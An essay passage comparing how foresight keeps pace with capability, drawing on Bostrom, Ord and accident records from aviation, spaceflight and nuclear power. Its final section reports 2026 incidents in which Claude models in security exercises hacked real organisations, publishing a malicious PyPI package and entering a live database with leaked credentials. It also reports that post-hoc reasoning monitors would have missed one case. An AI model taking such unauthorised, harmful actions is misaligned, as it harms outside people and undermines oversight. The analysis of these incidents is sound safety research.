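Competition makes restraint harder, because the least cautious agent decides whether the act happens. Suppose 20 organisations are considering a dangerous act, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If they all used the same predictor, the chance would be 5 percent, but if it was wrong, none of them could warn the others. More accurate predictors reduce both figures. Agreements to share evidence and wait for one another's objections would also help, and a capable system might be good at arranging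 them.

The methods for reducing surprises therefore all work best for acts that are slow, local and repeatable. Greater capability improves them all, but it also increases the number of acts for which they are hardest to use.

### Dangers that a capable system could remove

Counting only the new surprises from a capable system leaves out the old dangers it could prevent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would reduce many other existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. It could deflect asteroids, and it would reduce the risk of accidents with new technologies because it would make fewer mistakes than people, better recognise when precautions are necessary and carry them out more competently. If a single superintelligence held decisive power, it could also prevent harm from rivalry between states.

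Bostrom distinguishes risks that build up while the world remains vulnerable from risks that come with a particular transition. Humanity risks an asteroid strike every year until it can deflect one, so reaching a world with a safe superintelligence sooner would avoid years of exposure. But creating the superintelligence is itself a dangerous transition.

The size of the benefit depends on which dangers are removed. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at roughly 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. If these rough personal estimates are about right, preventing asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions would justify almost no additional risk from novel acts, and nearly all the benefit would have to come from controlling dangers that people create. The part of Bostrom's argument about those dangers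 depends most on a single system being in charge, an assumption that rules out competition. It also assumes that the system is well designed, so it shows that greater capability shrinks the unforeseeable only if the system already takes suitable precautions.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom described one way capability could increase danger. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white or grey, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. A better inventor draws faster. It might also see the colour of some balls before drawing them, so whether the danger increases depends on how often it could do so.

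### Accident rates in old and new technologies

Accident records provide real figures for the model. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that a passenger's risk of dying in an accident or attack fell from about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968 to 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018 to 2022, a factor of about 39. Because passenger numbers rose only roughly tenfold between those periods, far fewer people died each year.

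This is good evidence that foresight can outpace growth, but flights are not novel acts. A crash usually leaves wreckage and recordings, and engineers can then correct the fault in thousands of similar aircraft. Aviation became safe largely by learning from disasters small enough for the industry to survive, and people cannot learn this way from an act that can go wrong only once.

New kinds of aircraft are a closer comparison. Each generation of jets has had a lower accident rate than the one before, so engineers have carried knowledge over to new designs, though incompletely. Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a new flight-control program acted on a faulty reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

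After the Space Shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Two of the Shuttle's 135 missions ended in disaster. A 2011 NASA analysis concluded that the risk had been about 1 in 9 on the early flights and had fallen to about 1 in 90 by the end. The managers' estimates were least reliable on the early flights, when the danger was greatest.

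Nuclear power shows why the size of each surprise matters. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2016), Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette analysed 174 accidents and found that the number of costly ones per reactor per year had fallen since the 1970s. After Three Mile Island, moderately expensive accidents became rarer, but the most extreme ones made up a larger part of the danger. The chance that an accident costs more than x became roughly proportional to

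x^(−0.55).

Under this rule, accidents above a given cost are only about 3.5 times as common as accidents above ten times that cost. The larger, rarer accidents therefore contribute more to the expected total. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounted for about 60 percent of the cost of all 174 accidents. Estimates of such extremes depend on very few events, so the exponent is uncertain. Even so, an industry with a falling accident rate can still suffer a loss larger than all its earlier losses combined.

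Of these technologies, aviation has the best record. It also comes closest to meeting the conditions for safe learning: many similar trials, quick feedback and limited loss from each failure. The other cases suggest that improvement is slower, or harder to measure, when those conditions are missing.

### The intrusions of 2026

Recent AI systems provide a small example of the ability to act growing before judgement does. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a secret on a simulated company's network. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident.

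In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and spent most of the run getting past the registration checks. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new software. One leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. A less capable model with the same false instructions and open connection would probably have failed to register an account.

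Further tests led Anthropic to revise its July view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. The false statement about the internet makes the model look ignorant, but when Anthropic showed the outputs from the run one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79 percent of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly recognised such signs in about 1 percent of its steps. It usually described the signs as part of an elaborate simulation.

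Changing the model's belief was also not enough to change its behaviour. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan and added stronger evidence that the system was real. The share of replies in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent of the replays, much as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90 percent of the time when given immediately before its next step, but only 40 percent when given three steps earlier.

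The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but because the company had the same name as the fictional one, it assumed that the attack was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was in a copy of the whole internet. It stopped when it discovered its error, but it continued the attack in most replays from around that point.

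The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more weight on the supplier, since one outside company had built all four exercises. Better isolation would have prevented these intrusions, but a configuration mistake cannot be the whole explanation. In separate tests, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately provided an internet connection, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

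These incidents partly support the competence side, because the models had the evidence they needed and newer models do better. In a simulated version of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well this carries over to real systems, because the newer models took those actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

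The company had also failed to foresee the problem. Its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that gave mixed evidence about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Some of its newer monitors, which review a model's reasoning after the event, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

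If the fall from 80 to 30 percent carries over to real systems, it reduces the error rate by a factor of about 2.7. The number of harmful runs would still rise if developers ran more than 2.7 times as many such exercises without better isolation or monitoring. The damage from each run would also depend on how much further the newer models could get.
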